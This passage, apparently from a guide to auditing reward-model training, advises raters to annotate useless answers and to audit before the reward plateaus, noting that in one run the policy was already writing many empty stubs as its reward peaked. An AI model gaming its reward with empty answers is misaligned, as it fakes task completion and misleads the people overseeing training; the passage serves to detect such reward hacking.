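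Raters should also write a short note on every answer they mark as useless. Ma and colleagues required this of their five raters and used the notes to regenerate unsatisfactory answers in 156 of their 2,830 pairs, and a second time in 26 of those. Regenerating answers is a good way to clean a benchmark, but a test of a policy has to keep the policy's bad answers. In such a test, the notes are more useful for finding new kinds of empty answer, which the developer can add to the held-out pairs and to the next round of reward model training.

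The first audit should come before the reward stops rising. In Goldstein and colleagues' IFTrain run, the policy was already writing many stubs by the time the reward reached its maximum.
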